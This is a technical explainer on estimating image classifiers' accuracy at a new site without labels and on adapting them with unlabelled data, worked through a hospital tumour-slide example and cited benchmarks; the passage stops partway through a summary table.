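Two networks picked at random disagree with exactly the same probability. The equality no longer holds when the networks make the same mistake. If every network has learned that dark stain means tumour, they agree on all the dark slides, even where they are wrong, and the method counts none of those errors. On the product reviews, the estimate from the disagreement between two models was off by 17.9 points, compared with 1.6 for ATC.

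Agreement-on-the-line, which Baek and colleagues described in 2022, requires a collection of models. When many models' target accuracy is plotted against their source accuracy, the points often fall close to a straight line (after a rescaling that stretches the ends of the scale). Baek and colleagues found that when this happens, the rates at which pairs of models agree tend to follow the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a deployer can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. Ignoring the rescaling, suppose that pairs agreeing on 80% of source cases agree on 65% of target cases, and pairs agreeing on 90% of source cases agree on 80% of target cases. A model with 86% source accuracy would then have an estimated target accuracy of 74%. The method assumes that accuracy and agreement follow the same line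 at this site, but without target labels the deployer can check only that agreement follows a line.

### Consistency under augmentation

A deployer can also test whether a prediction stays the same when the image is changed slightly. The deployer makes several augmented versions of each target image, records how often the model gives them the same label, and averages this rate over all the images. The test relies on the assumption that a prediction that changes under harmless alterations is more likely to be wrong. The average can be used to compare models or sites, but converting it into an accuracy estimate requires labelled data from several sites or simulated shifts.

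A model's predictions can be consistent across augmentations and still be wrong. Suppose the model mistakes the fourth hospital's stain for a sign of tumour. Rotating, cropping or slightly blurring a normal patch does not change the stain, so the model calls every version tumour and gets a perfect consistency score. A model that called every patch normal would also score perfectly. The check can reveal only errors that depend on something the augmentation changes, so stain colour jitter would be a better choice here than rotation.

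### Comparing predicted and expected class frequencies

Confidence optimal transport (COT) also uses the model's probabilities, but compares them with the class frequencies the deployer expects. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, assume that these are close to the source frequencies. The method has three steps:

1. Collect the model's class probabilities for every target input.
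2. Make an equally long list of labels in the source proportions.
3. Pair each input with one label so that the total cost is as low as possible. With two classes, the cost of a pair is one minus the probability the model gave to that label. The average cost is the estimated error rate.

Suppose half the source patches contain tumour. Of 1,000 patches at the fourth hospital, the model calls 800 tumour and 200 normal, always with 95% confidence. Average confidence gives an estimated error rate of 5%. COT matches the predictions to 500 tumour labels and 500 normal ones, the same split as in the source data. It pairs 500 of the patches called tumour with tumour labels and the 200 called normal with normal labels, with a mismatch of 0.05 each. The remaining 300 patches called tumour have to take normal labels, with a mismatch of 0.95 each. COT's estimated error rate is the average mismatch, (700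 × 0.05 + 300 × 0.95) / 1,000, or 32%.

If tumour makes up half the patches, at least 300 of the flagged ones must be normal, so the error estimate of 32% is much closer to the truth than the estimate of 5%. If 80% of the fourth hospital's patches are tumour, the model may be doing well and most of the error COT estimates may not be real. Lu and colleagues show that COT's error estimate is never lower than the one from average confidence, which makes COT the more cautious method. They think class frequencies in real shifts typically stay close to the source's, which seems too optimistic for hospitals and camera traps.

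The mismatch between predicted and true class frequencies seems to be an important reason why confidence is misleading. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that estimates based on average confidence also tend to be too high for radar, and that the size of the error is closely related to how far the predicted class frequencies shift. It proposes a similar transport method that uses the training set's class frequencies as its reference.

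### Ten methods on 29 datasets

Researchers had tested most of these methods on different models and datasets, mainly photographs with artificial damage such as added noise. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of them on 29 datasets using 1,444 trained models, with 30 to 120 models per dataset. Six of the ten are ATC, difference of confidences, agreement, augmentation consistency, COT and a thresholded version of COT. The other four compute scores from the spread of the model's outputs or internal features.

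For each dataset, Yu and colleagues ranked the models by a method's score and by their true accuracy, then computed Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are in the same order, 0 means they have no relationship, and −1 means they are in reverse order. They called a method effective on a dataset if its correlation was above 0.7.

| Dataset | What differs at the target | ATC | Augmentation consistency | Agreement | COT | Methods above 0.7 |
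|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial damage to photographs | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 9 |
| RxRx1 | Batch of the cell experiment | 0.98 | −0.54 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 6 |
| FMoW | Year and region | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 4 |
| iWildCam | Camera location | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0 |
| TerraInc | Camera location | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.42 | −0.12 | 0 |
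| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.80 | 2 |
| CheXpert | Only X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.79 | 1 |

Agreement passed 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets and ATC on 19, but both did badly on the tissue slides and camera-trap pictures. No method passed 0.7 on either camera-trap dataset. On Camelyon17, the models ranked highest by agreement tended to be the least accurate at the test hospital. One plausible reason is that many of the networks made the same errors on slides with the unfamiliar stain, so the few that classified those slides correctly disagreed with the rest.

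COT's 0.80 on Camelyon17 is less encouraging than it looks, because the dataset's balanced classes exactly satisfy COT's assumption about class frequencies. Everyone in the CheXpert test set is ill, which completely violates that assumption, and COT ranked the models there in almost the reverse of the correct order.

Yu and colleagues traced many of the worst failures to shortcuts. In a dataset of faces, models learn to associate blond hair with women, so they confidently misclassify blond men. To check that the narrow test set wasn't the cause, the researchers tested five methods on single categories of another dataset without a strong shortcut. The average correlation for each category stayed between 0.64 and 0.79. Hospital data can also contain such shortcuts. ATC and augmentation consistency ranked models better when the networks were pre-trained without class labels, as CLIP is, perhaps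 because those networks were less overconfident.

These correlations measure how well a method ranks models at one site, not how close its accuracy estimates are to the truth. A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would have a correlation of 1. If all the models were between 90% and 91% accurate, a method could estimate each one's accuracy to within a point and still have a correlation near zero.

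Difference of confidences can estimate accuracy fairly closely and still rank models badly. On RxRx1, Garg and colleagues found that its accuracy estimates were off by only about 6 points, but its rank correlation in ODP-Bench was −0.74. The benchmark ranks models only by their change in confidence and ignores their source accuracy, so a poor model whose confidence was always low can rank well because its confidence has little room to fall.

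A hospital choosing among several models needs a good ranking, while one that already has a model needs an accurate estimate of that model's performance. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six chest X-ray foundation models for three moves between hospitals. It groups the target images by the model's output and trains extra classifiers that treat each group as all diseased, then as all healthy. The difference between the results indicates how mixed the group is. The best of several rank correlations was 0.943, which with six models means that one pair of neighbours was in the wrong order. That is a good result, but six models are a very small sample.

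### Detecting a change and detecting harm

A simpler question is whether the inputs have changed at all. A two-sample test answers it as follows:

1. Take, say, 200 source images and 200 target images, and summarise each by the network's internal features.
2. Measure the distance between the two groups' average features.
3. Shuffle all 400 images into two new groups of 200 and measure again. Repeat this 999 times.
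4. Raise an alarm if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one.

Rabanser and colleagues compared many such tests in *Failing Loudly* (2019). *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work as showing that a test's power to detect a shift depends on the kind of shift, the features the test uses and the number of features. With enough images, a test will detect even trivial differences, and the source and target hospitals almost always differ in some way. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) says that detecting drift does not adequately measure its effect on performance.

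Badea and colleagues constructed shifts that change the inputs to a classifier's final layer without changing its outputs. Their chest X-ray networks turn each image into 1,024 features, from which a final linear layer computes the outputs. Because there are far fewer outputs than features, the features can move in many directions without affecting any output. The researchers moved the features along such a direction by three different amounts in each of two networks. A monitor on the features raised an alarm in all six cases, while a monitor on the outputs did not raise any.

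They then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and changes of brightness. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. They measured harm by the rise in the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. The shift in the average output probability predicted this rise with about half the error of guessing the average rise from other kinds of alteration. The feature measurements did no better than that guess. For losses in AUROC, the shift in average probability did worse than guessing, while a feature measurement did much better. So an alarm system has to suit the performance measure the hospital cares about. The alterations were artificial, and both networks were already weak on these images (AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71), so the exact figures may not carry over to a real change of hospital.

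*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg et al., 2023) presents a test designed to ignore harmless changes. It trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed model on source data while disagreeing with it as much as possible on the target inputs. If they can disagree with it much more at the target than on fresh source data, the source labels don't determine the right answers at the target, and the test raises an alarm. If a hospital has only replaced a scanner, and the replacement affects nothing relevant to the diagnosis, the new classifiers should rarely be able to disagree with the deployed model. The test does not check for changes in labelling rules, which need not alter the inputs.

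### An error bound from disagreement

Rosenfeld and Garg used a similar idea in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) to get an upper limit on the error rate. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the deployed model on source data and disagree with it on target data. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, the bound is

target error ≤ source error + (disagreement with critic at target − disagreement with critic at source)

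Suppose the deployed model is wrong on 10% of source cases, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source cases and 20% of target cases. The target error should then be at most 10 + 20 − 3 = 27%.

A model's error rate is the rate at which it disagrees with the true labels, so its error rises from source to target by exactly as much as that disagreement does. Because the true labels at the target are unknown, Rosenfeld and Garg replace them with the critic whose disagreement with the model rises most. They assume that the model's disagreement with the true labels rises no more than its disagreement with this critic. Everything else in the bound can be measured or proved, which explains the "almost" in the title.

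The bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues considers every pair of models in a class, including models very different from the deployed one. In this bound, one of the pair is always the deployed model, so the result is usually much tighter. The risk is that the critic is too weak. It is usually a new final layer on the deployed network's features, so if the network gives a tumour patch and a normal patch the same features, such a critic cannot tell them apart. Like the test by Ginsberg and colleagues, this bound also doesn't account for changes in labelling rules, so it can stay near 10% however many labels a new rule changes.

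### Tests on medical images

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested label-free estimates on real differences between hospitals. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) trained a model for each of three conditions on each of three large chest X-ray collections. They then estimated each model's performance on new images from the same collection and on images from the other two. Accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.7 points on the model's own collection and 5 points on the others.

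An error of 5 points can hide a useless model when the condition is rare. If 5% of patients have a collapsed lung, a model that never reports one is 95% accurate. Flühmann and colleagues therefore extended ATC to other measures. Their version sets one threshold for the model's positive answers and another for its negative ones, estimates how many of each are correct, and computes sensitivity, specificity and precision from those counts. It did best overall on the outside collections. Estimates from average confidence alone were far off for precision.

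They also simulated two kinds of shift. In one, they added white bars to most X-rays that showed fluid around the lungs and to few of the others, so that the model learned to use the bars. When they reversed the pattern in the test images, the estimates fell along with the true performance but stayed too high. In the other, they varied the share of patients with fluid, originally 38%, from 5% to 95%. Every method struggled, especially with precision and other measures that depend on prevalence, which is a serious weakness for use at new hospitals.

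A larger test came in October 2026. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, describe MOVAL, a tool that calibrates confidence separately for each class and averages several estimates. They tested it on photographs of everyday objects, on skin-lesion images from seven datasets collected outside the source institution, and on MRI scans from other scanners and sites. These are its average errors over the three classification tasks:

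| Measure | Best existing method, average error in points | MOVAL, average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| AUROC | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| F1 | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| Sensitivity | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Precision | 27.3 | 24.1 |

MOVAL improves every figure, but with a sensitivity estimate that is typically 16 points off, a hospital can't tell whether a model misses one lesion in ten or one in four. The estimates were better for outlining organs and lesions on MRI, with average errors in F1 of 3.4 points on two-dimensional slices and 7.7 on whole volumes. Only seven of the 197 shifts in the classification tests were real changes of institution, and the rest were artificial damage to photographs. The combination of estimates that MOVAL averages also varied by task, and a deployer without labels would have no sure way to choose it.

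According to Li and colleagues, the tool needs the same labelling rules and patient population at both sites, and preferably similar prevalence. It is best suited to a hospital with similar patients and a different scanner. For more severe shifts, they recommend checking against a small labelled sample.

Some developers instead simulate the new site using labelled source images. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) alters X-rays to look as if they came from a different scanner or a patient of the other sex, then uses the known labels to measure the change in performance. Across models and shifts, the simulated changes in performance had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) uses language-model agents to choose which changes to simulate. In its test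 of a melanoma classifier meant for rural clinics with smartphone cameras, a modest change in brightness cut sensitivity from 59% to 47%. Simulation avoids guessing at labels but covers only the differences that someone thought to simulate. A hospital could use its unlabelled images to check whether the simulated ones resemble them.

### When the checks agree and when they conflict

Suppose average confidence, difference of confidences and ATC all put the model's accuracy at the fourth hospital near 85%. This is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because all three methods use the same output probabilities. A stain that causes confident errors would make all three estimates too high. Agreement between models trained with different seeds adds some information, but those models learned from the same source slides and may share the same shortcut.

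The result is more reassuring if COT also gives about 85% and the hospital knows that its prevalence and labelling rules match the source's. The predicted class frequencies then can't be far from the true ones, which rules out a large one-sided error such as classifying most normal tissue as tumour. Errors in both directions could still cancel out in the totals, so the hospital can't conclude that the model is 85% accurate. It has found no sign of failure, which is a reason to go on to a test with labels while the model has no influence on care.

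A low accuracy estimate usually deserves more attention than a high one, because confidence-based methods tend to overestimate accuracy. If they predict a large drop, the hospital should suspect that the true drop is at least as large. COT is the exception, since a change in prevalence can make it greatly underestimate accuracy.

When estimates conflict, averaging them is a mistake. In the example with 800 flagged patches, average confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 95%, while COT gives 68%. The mean of the two, about 82%, follows from neither method's assumption. Either tumour is much more common at the fourth hospital than at the source, or the model is flagging hundreds of normal patches. The hospital's diagnostic records may show which is more likely before anyone labels a patch.

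If the features have changed but the outputs haven't, the hospital should check its scanner settings and image processing before looking for a fault in the model. If models trained with different seeds are confident but disagree with each other, this suggests that the source data didn't determine the right answer for these images. The hospital should then put little trust in the confidence-based estimates and have a pathologist look at the disputed patches first.

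## Adapting a model with unlabelled data

The fourth hospital's unlabelled slides can also help retrain the model. The labelled source slides show what tumours look like, and the new slides show what tissue looks like at this hospital. Adaptation methods differ mainly in how they connect the two. Self-training uses the model's own predictions, consistency training uses augmentation, and several well-known methods combine both.

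### Pseudo-labelling

The simplest form of self-training is a method that D.-H. Lee proposed in 2013 under the name Pseudo-Label. In the version that Sagawa and colleagues tested, each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled source images and a batch of unlabelled target images.
2. Run the model on the target images and take the most probable class for each one as its pseudo-label.
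3. Ignore the target images whose highest probability is below a threshold.
4. Adjust the model's weights to reduce its error on the source labels plus λ times its error on the pseudo-labels.

The factor λ starts at zero and rises steadily over the first 40% of training, because most pseudo-labels are wrong while the model is still inaccurate.

A model can learn from its own answers because training on one patch also changes its predictions for similar ones. Suppose it gives a patch a 96% probability of tumour. The pseudo-label counts as 100%, so training pushes the probability up. The weights it changes affect every patch, so similar patches with a probability of 80% or 60% also move towards tumour. Over many steps, the boundary between the classes moves away from places where target images are common and settles in a gap between groups of them. This helps if the gap separates tumour from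 normal tissue, but does harm if it separates dark slides from pale ones.

### FixMatch

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, add consistency training to pseudo-labels. They augment every unlabelled image in two ways. The weak version is only flipped or shifted slightly, while the strong version has heavy random distortions, such as altered colours, and a blanked-out square. For each unlabelled image, the method then works like this:

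1. Run the model on the weak version.
2. If the highest class probability reaches the threshold, usually 0.95, keep that class as the pseudo-label. Otherwise skip the image for this step.
3. Train the model to predict the pseudo-label from the strong version.

The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, has a labelled part and an unlabelled part:

L = ℓₛ + λℓᵤ

ℓₛ = (1/B) Σ H(y_b, p(α(x_b))), summed over the B labelled images

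ℓᵤ = (1/M) Σ 1[max q_b ≥ τ] × H(q̂_b, p(A(u_b))), summed over the M unlabelled images

The symbols mean:

- x_b is a labelled image, y_b its label, and u_b an unlabelled image.
- α is weak augmentation and A is strong augmentation.
- p(·) is the list of class probabilities that the model gives an image.
- q_b is p(α(u_b)), the model's probabilities for the weak version, and q̂_b is the most probable class in that list, which serves as the pseudo-label.
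- τ is the threshold, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't.
- H is the cross-entropy. For a label that names one class, it is −log of the probability that the model gives to that class.
- λ sets how much the unlabelled part counts.

Sohn and colleagues set B to 64, M to 448, τ to 0.95 and λ to 1.

Suppose the weak version of a patch gets a 97% probability of tumour and the strong version gets 60%. The patch passes the threshold and adds −log 0.60, or 0.51, to the sum. Once the strong version also reaches 97%, the patch adds only 0.03. A patch whose weak version gets 90% adds nothing because it falls below the threshold. Because the formula divides by all M images, not just those that pass, the unlabelled part is small while the model is rarely confident and grows as training proceeds. Sohn and colleagues think this is why they didn't need to raise λ gradually.

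The method depends on the difference between the weak and strong versions. Sohn and colleagues tested this on everyday photographs in ten classes, only 250 of them labelled. When they used weak augmentation for both versions, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to guessing. When they used strong augmentation for both, training broke down early. They also found that low thresholds let more images through but reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points, so a few reliable pseudo-labels helped more than many doubtful ones. In these experiments, though, the labelled and unlabelled photographs came from the same source. At a new hospital, a probability of 95% may not mean that the model is right 95% of the time.

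### One round with 1,000 slides

Suppose the fourth hospital runs its model on 1,000 unlabelled slides and, for simplicity, that the model gives each slide one label. 600 of these predictions pass the threshold. If 95% of those 600 are right, 30 wrong labels enter training, but if only 70% are right, 180 do. The hospital can't tell which has happened, because it sees 600 confident predictions either way.

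The effect of the wrong labels depends on how they are distributed. If the 30 errors are scattered, each mislabelled slide resembles many others with correct labels. A model that learns the general pattern will probably label some of the 30 slides correctly, so the next round will start with fewer errors.

The 180 errors might instead all be normal slides with a dark stain, which the model mistakes for tumour. Say that another 20 dark normal slides passed with the correct label. Among dark normal slides, wrong labels then outnumber right ones by nine to one, and the model learns that dark means tumour. This changes the next round in three ways:

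- The 20 dark normal slides with correct labels now get wrong ones.
- Another 100 dark normal slides, which the model had called tumour with about 80% confidence, now pass the threshold with the wrong label.
- Suppose that 100 paler slides also pass for the first time, with correct labels.

The second round therefore has 800 pseudo-labels, of which 300 are wrong. Their accuracy has dropped from 70% to 62.5%, although the model is more confident and the share of slides that pass the threshold has risen from 60% to 80%. The labelled source slides don't correct the mistake if none of them is this dark. Raising the threshold might not help either, since it would remove difficult slides with correct labels before it removed confident errors.

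If the loss gives too much weight to labels that the model produced itself, agreeing with those labels matters more than classifying the labelled examples correctly, and the model stops learning anything new. *Mean teachers are better role models* (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017) describes this problem and calls it confirmation bias.

### Slower teachers

Pseudo-Label and FixMatch produce new pseudo-labels at every step, using a model that is still in training. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, separate the model that labels, the teacher, from the model that learns, the student:

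1. Train the teacher on the labelled images until it stops improving.
2. Let the teacher label the unlabelled images, without distorting them.
3. Train a student of at least the same size on both sets of images, with noise. The noise consists of strong augmentation and of randomly switching off parts of the network, a technique known as dropout.
4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat from step 2.

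Xie and colleagues train the teacher first because a network's predictions are all uncertain early in training, and requiring them to be consistent at that point tends to keep them uncertain. Other methods avoid this by using thresholds or gradually raising λ, which gives developers more settings to choose. Only the student gets noise, so the teacher labels clean images with its whole network and the student has to reach the same answers despite the noise.

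The pseudo-labels stay fixed while each student trains, so errors can spread only when a student becomes the teacher. Xie and colleagues did this three times for their best model, and Sagawa and colleagues ran two rounds. On the tissue slides, Sagawa and colleagues found that Noisy Student did better than standard training with the same augmentation, and Pseudo-Label and FixMatch did worse. They suggest that updating pseudo-labels at every step may be harmful. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the speed of updating, because their Noisy Student also used dropout and had no confidence threshold.

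In the original Noisy Student method, Xie and colleagues discarded images that the teacher classified with low confidence, then duplicated or removed others until every class had the same number, because their labelled classes were about equally common. A hospital should not copy this balancing without thought, since if 5% of its slides contain tumour, the model would train on a very different mixture from the hospital's own. The method also takes a lot of computation because each round trains a complete model. Xie and colleagues' largest model took six days to train on 2,048 processor cores, though a tumour classifier would normally be far smaller.

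Tarvainen and Valpola's mean teacher updates the teacher at every step, but only slightly. The teacher is a running average of the student:

θ′ₜ = αθ′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)θₜ

Here θₜ is the student's weights after step t, θ′ₜ is the teacher's weights, and α is a number just below 1. With α at 0.999, each new student contributes 0.1% of the teacher, and about half of the teacher comes from the last 700 steps. The student trains on the labelled images and also tries to match the teacher on all images, by minimising the average of

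‖f(x, θ′, η′) − f(x, θ, η)‖²

where f gives the class probabilities for image x, and η and η′ are different random noise, such as augmentation or dropout. The student copies the teacher's probabilities as they are, with no threshold and no conversion into a single class.

Averaging makes the teacher more accurate than the student because it smooths out step-to-step fluctuations. It does little to correct errors the student makes consistently, such as mistaking a dark stain for tumour, because after a few thousand steps the average contains the same errors. The method is also sensitive to its settings. In tests on photographs of house numbers with 250 labels, Tarvainen and Valpola found that α and the weight of the matching term each worked well only within a roughly tenfold range, and performance fell quickly outside it.

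### Why consistency training can work

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove that a student can end up more accurate than its teacher without seeing any new labels. Call two images neighbours if augmentation, together with a very small further change, can turn them into the same image. Let w be the largest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class. The theorem requires that:

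- the teacher is mostly right in every class, with w below one third;
- any group of images that makes up a share w or less of its class has neighbours in that class that make up at least k times as large a share (or the whole class), where k is greater than 3;
- only a small share s of images have augmented versions that look like a different class.

The student minimises a weighted sum of its disagreements with the pseudo-labels and its inconsistencies between augmented versions of an image. If c is the smaller of k and 1/w, then

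student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × teacher's error + 2c/(c − 1) × s

For example, suppose the 600 slides that passed the threshold are the only images, 300 tumour and 300 normal, and that k is 6 and s is zero. If the teacher mislabels 30 slides, c is 6 and the student makes at most 2/5 × 30 = 12 errors. If the teacher mislabels 90 in each class, w is 30%, c drops to 3.3, and the student makes at most 154 errors, compared with the teacher's 180. If all 180 errors are on normal slides, the teacher has mislabelled 60% of that class, and the theorem gives no limit on the student's errors.

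The proof works by counting the slides on which the student and teacher disagree. Suppose the teacher mislabels 30 slides and the student repeats 10 of those errors. If k is 6, those 10 slides and their neighbours number at least 60. The teacher mislabelled at most 30 of the 60, so it labelled at least 30 correctly. A perfectly consistent student gives neighbours the same label, so it gets those 30 wrong. It also disagrees with the teacher on the 20 slides where it corrected the teacher's errors, which makes at least 50 disagreements. A student that got every slide right would disagree with the teacher on only 30. So the student that agrees best with the pseudo-labels, while staying consistent, can't repeat that many of the teacher's errors.

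This is why the choice of augmentation matters so much. Suppose the 30 mislabelled slides are all the dark normal slides at the hospital. Rotating or cropping a dark slide produces another dark slide, so these slides have no neighbours outside their own group, and the student can label them all as tumour and still be consistent. Stain colour jitter links them to the 270 paler normal slides, most of which have correct labels. The student then can't repeat the error without either giving inconsistent labels or mislabelling the paler slides too. Stronger augmentation generally increases k, but it also increases s if it makes normal tissue look like tumour.

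The choice of labelled examples can greatly affect accuracy. Sohn and colleagues ran FixMatch with one labelled photograph in each of ten classes, using the same settings each time but different photographs. When the photographs were highly typical of their classes, median accuracy was 78%. When they were highly untypical, accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing.

A hospital can't check whether Wei and colleagues' conditions hold. It would need true labels, and even a large collection of slides wouldn't be enough, because two real slides are almost never close enough to be neighbours. The condition on neighbours applies to all the images that could occur, and the network has to generalise to those that lie between the ones it has seen. Wei and colleagues used computer-generated images to show that the condition is realistic for photographs. Their theorem also describes an ideal student that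 stays consistent under every possible augmentation, whereas FixMatch tries a few at random. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why consistency training can succeed than for predicting whether it will succeed at a particular site.

Sometimes any change to the input could alter the correct label. Bandara and Patel (2022), in *Revisiting Consistency Regularization for Semi-supervised Change Detection in Remote Sensing Images*, train networks to compare two satellite images of the same place and mark what has changed, such as a new building. Altering one of the images could itself introduce a change. They also found that the border between changed and unchanged areas didn't coincide with a gap between groups of similar data in the raw images, but did in the difference between the features the network extracted from each image. They therefore add small random changes to this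 difference and train the network to give the same answer. This could be useful for other data without an obvious augmentation, although someone still has to check that the features have such gaps.

### Matching source and target features

A different approach makes the source and target data look alike inside the network, so that a classifier trained on one should also work on the other. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, do this with a method known as DANN. It has a network that turns images into features, a classifier that predicts the label from the features, and a second classifier that predicts whether the features came from a source or a target image. Training changes the features so that they

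minimise (label error on source images) − λ × (error of the site classifier)

while the site classifier tries to make its own error as small as possible. A device called a gradient reversal layer lets ordinary training software do both at once. It passes features to the site classifier unchanged, but reverses the sign of the correction that comes back. A change that would have made the site easier to recognise thus makes it harder.

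Ganin and colleagues derived DANN from the bound by Ben-David and colleagues. If the site classifier does no better than chance, the divergence in that bound is close to zero, but the lowest joint error can still be large. DANN could place the target's normal patches where the source's tumour patches are, and the two sets of features would still match perfectly. This is more likely when prevalence differs between the sites.

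Correlation alignment (CORAL) is simpler because it needs no second classifier. In the version that Sagawa and colleagues tested, it adds this penalty to the training loss:

‖m_S − m_T‖² + ‖C_S − C_T‖²

Here m_S and m_T are the average features of a batch of source images and a batch of target images, and C_S and C_T are their covariance matrices, which record how each pair of features varies together. If a hospital's stain adds the same vector to the features of every patch, the first term of the penalty pushes the network to remove it. But two sets of features can still differ when their averages and covariances match, and neither CORAL nor DANN ensures that tumour is matched with tumour.

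### Pre-training on the site's own images

A hospital can also pre-train a network on its unlabelled slides before training it to identify tumours. SwAV does this by self-supervision, meaning that the training task comes from the images themselves. It assigns images to clusters and trains the network to put differently augmented versions of one image in the same cluster. Sagawa and colleagues used SwAV to pre-train a network on the unlabelled target images, then trained it on the labelled source images in the usual way.

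The pre-training doesn't use tumour predictions, so it can't reinforce wrong diagnoses. However, it assumes that features useful for grouping images are also useful for finding tumours. This could fail if the clusters mainly reflected the stain or tissue type. The augmentation should help prevent this because it includes colour changes and random conversion to greyscale. A network that has to put the grey and coloured versions of a patch in the same cluster can't rely much on the exact shade of pink. But the later training uses only source labels and could teach the network to depend on colour again.

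SwAV needs a lot of computation. Sagawa and colleagues allowed up to 400 passes through the unlabelled images, stopping sooner if progress stalled. They used about ten clusters for each class and changed another setting to stop the network from giving all images the same features. They didn't tune the pre-training for each dataset, so a hospital that has time to tune it might get better results.

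### Pairing images from different sites

Bartlett, Romiti and colleagues (2022), in *Okapi*, also use consistency training, but they compare an image with a similar one from another site instead of an augmented copy. For camera traps, an ideal pair would be two pictures of the same species in front of different cameras. The method works as follows:

1. For each image, find the images from other sites whose features are most similar.
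2. Discard doubtful matches. A small classifier estimates how likely each image is to come from each site. The method drops images whose site is too easy to recognise, and pairs whose estimates are too far apart.
3. Train the network to give the remaining pairs more similar features, while also training it on the labelled images.

Okapi searches only recent images, whose features it keeps in memory, because searching the whole dataset after every step would take too long. It computes those features with a slowly changing average of the network's weights, much as the mean teacher method does.

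The method needs no augmentation and compares features instead of class probabilities, so it also works for text and for predicting quantities such as wealth. It needs a record of which site each image came from. If the labelled and unlabelled images come from entirely different sites, it only needs a record of which of the two groups each image belongs to.

Okapi assumes that the most similar image from another site usually has the same label. If it pairs a coyote with a bobcat, training will make the two species harder to tell apart. The filter in step 2 reduces this risk, and when Bartlett and colleagues predicted wealth without it, the results were slightly worse and more variable. The filter may work less well in pathology, because networks recognise a slide's hospital so easily that the filter could reject most slides. Okapi has a setting that makes the site estimates less extreme,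 but someone would have to choose its value.

### Adapting during use

The methods so far all need the labelled source data, which a hospital may not have. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adapts a model using only the images that arrive during use.

Tent works through the network's normalisation layers. Such a layer takes each feature x and computes

γ × (x − m)/d + β

where m and d are the feature's usual mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on source slides. If the fourth hospital's stain raises it by 3 on every slide, then (x − m)/d averages 3 instead of 0, and the later layers receive values they have rarely seen. Computing m from the new hospital's slides brings the average back to 0.

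For each batch of new images, Tent does the following:

1. Replace the source values of m and d with values from this batch.
2. Make the predictions.
3. Measure their average entropy, and adjust γ and β slightly to reduce it. The adjustment takes effect from the next batch.

Entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the predicted probability of each class and the sum is over all classes. With two classes, it is 0.69 for a prediction of 50% and 0.20 for one of 95%, so reducing entropy makes the model more confident. This method is closely related to pseudo-labelling and has the same weakness, since a model that called every slide normal with complete confidence would have an entropy of zero. Tent limits this risk by adjusting many predictions together and by changing only γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the network's weights.

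Tent therefore also needs a model that is already mostly right. Wang and colleagues tested it on a model that had been trained on handwritten digits and had to read photographed house numbers. Adaptation raised the model's error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. A method that trained on source and target images together reduced it to 38.7%.

A cautious deployer can do step 1 alone, which updates the normalisation without training on any guesses. This still relies on each batch containing a typical mixture of images. If a batch is mostly tumour, subtracting the new mean will remove part of the difference between tumour and normal tissue as well as the effect of the stain.

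Later methods try to make entropy reduction safer. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), EATA trains only on predictions whose entropy is already low, much as FixMatch uses a threshold. SAR looks for weights that can change slightly without changing the entropy much. MEMO averages the predictions for several augmented versions of an image and reduces the entropy of that average, which favours consistent answers as well as confident ones.

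*Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) warns that errors can also build up when a model adapts for a long time. The survey describes AETTA, a method that monitors accuracy during adaptation by running the model several times with dropout and measuring how often the predictions disagree. Like other estimates based on disagreement, it can miss errors on which all the runs agree. A hospital that lets a model adapt during use should at least keep a copy of the original, so that it can compare the two and switch back.

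### Requirements and tuning

| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | Computation and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Label | Labelled source, unlabelled target | Confident predictions are mostly right | One training run; threshold, λ and its schedule |
| FixMatch | Labelled source, unlabelled target | Confident predictions are mostly right, and strong augmentation keeps the label | One run with many unlabelled images per step; threshold, λ, augmentation |
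| Noisy Student | Labelled source, unlabelled target | The first teacher is mostly right in every class | A full training run per round; number of rounds, noise |
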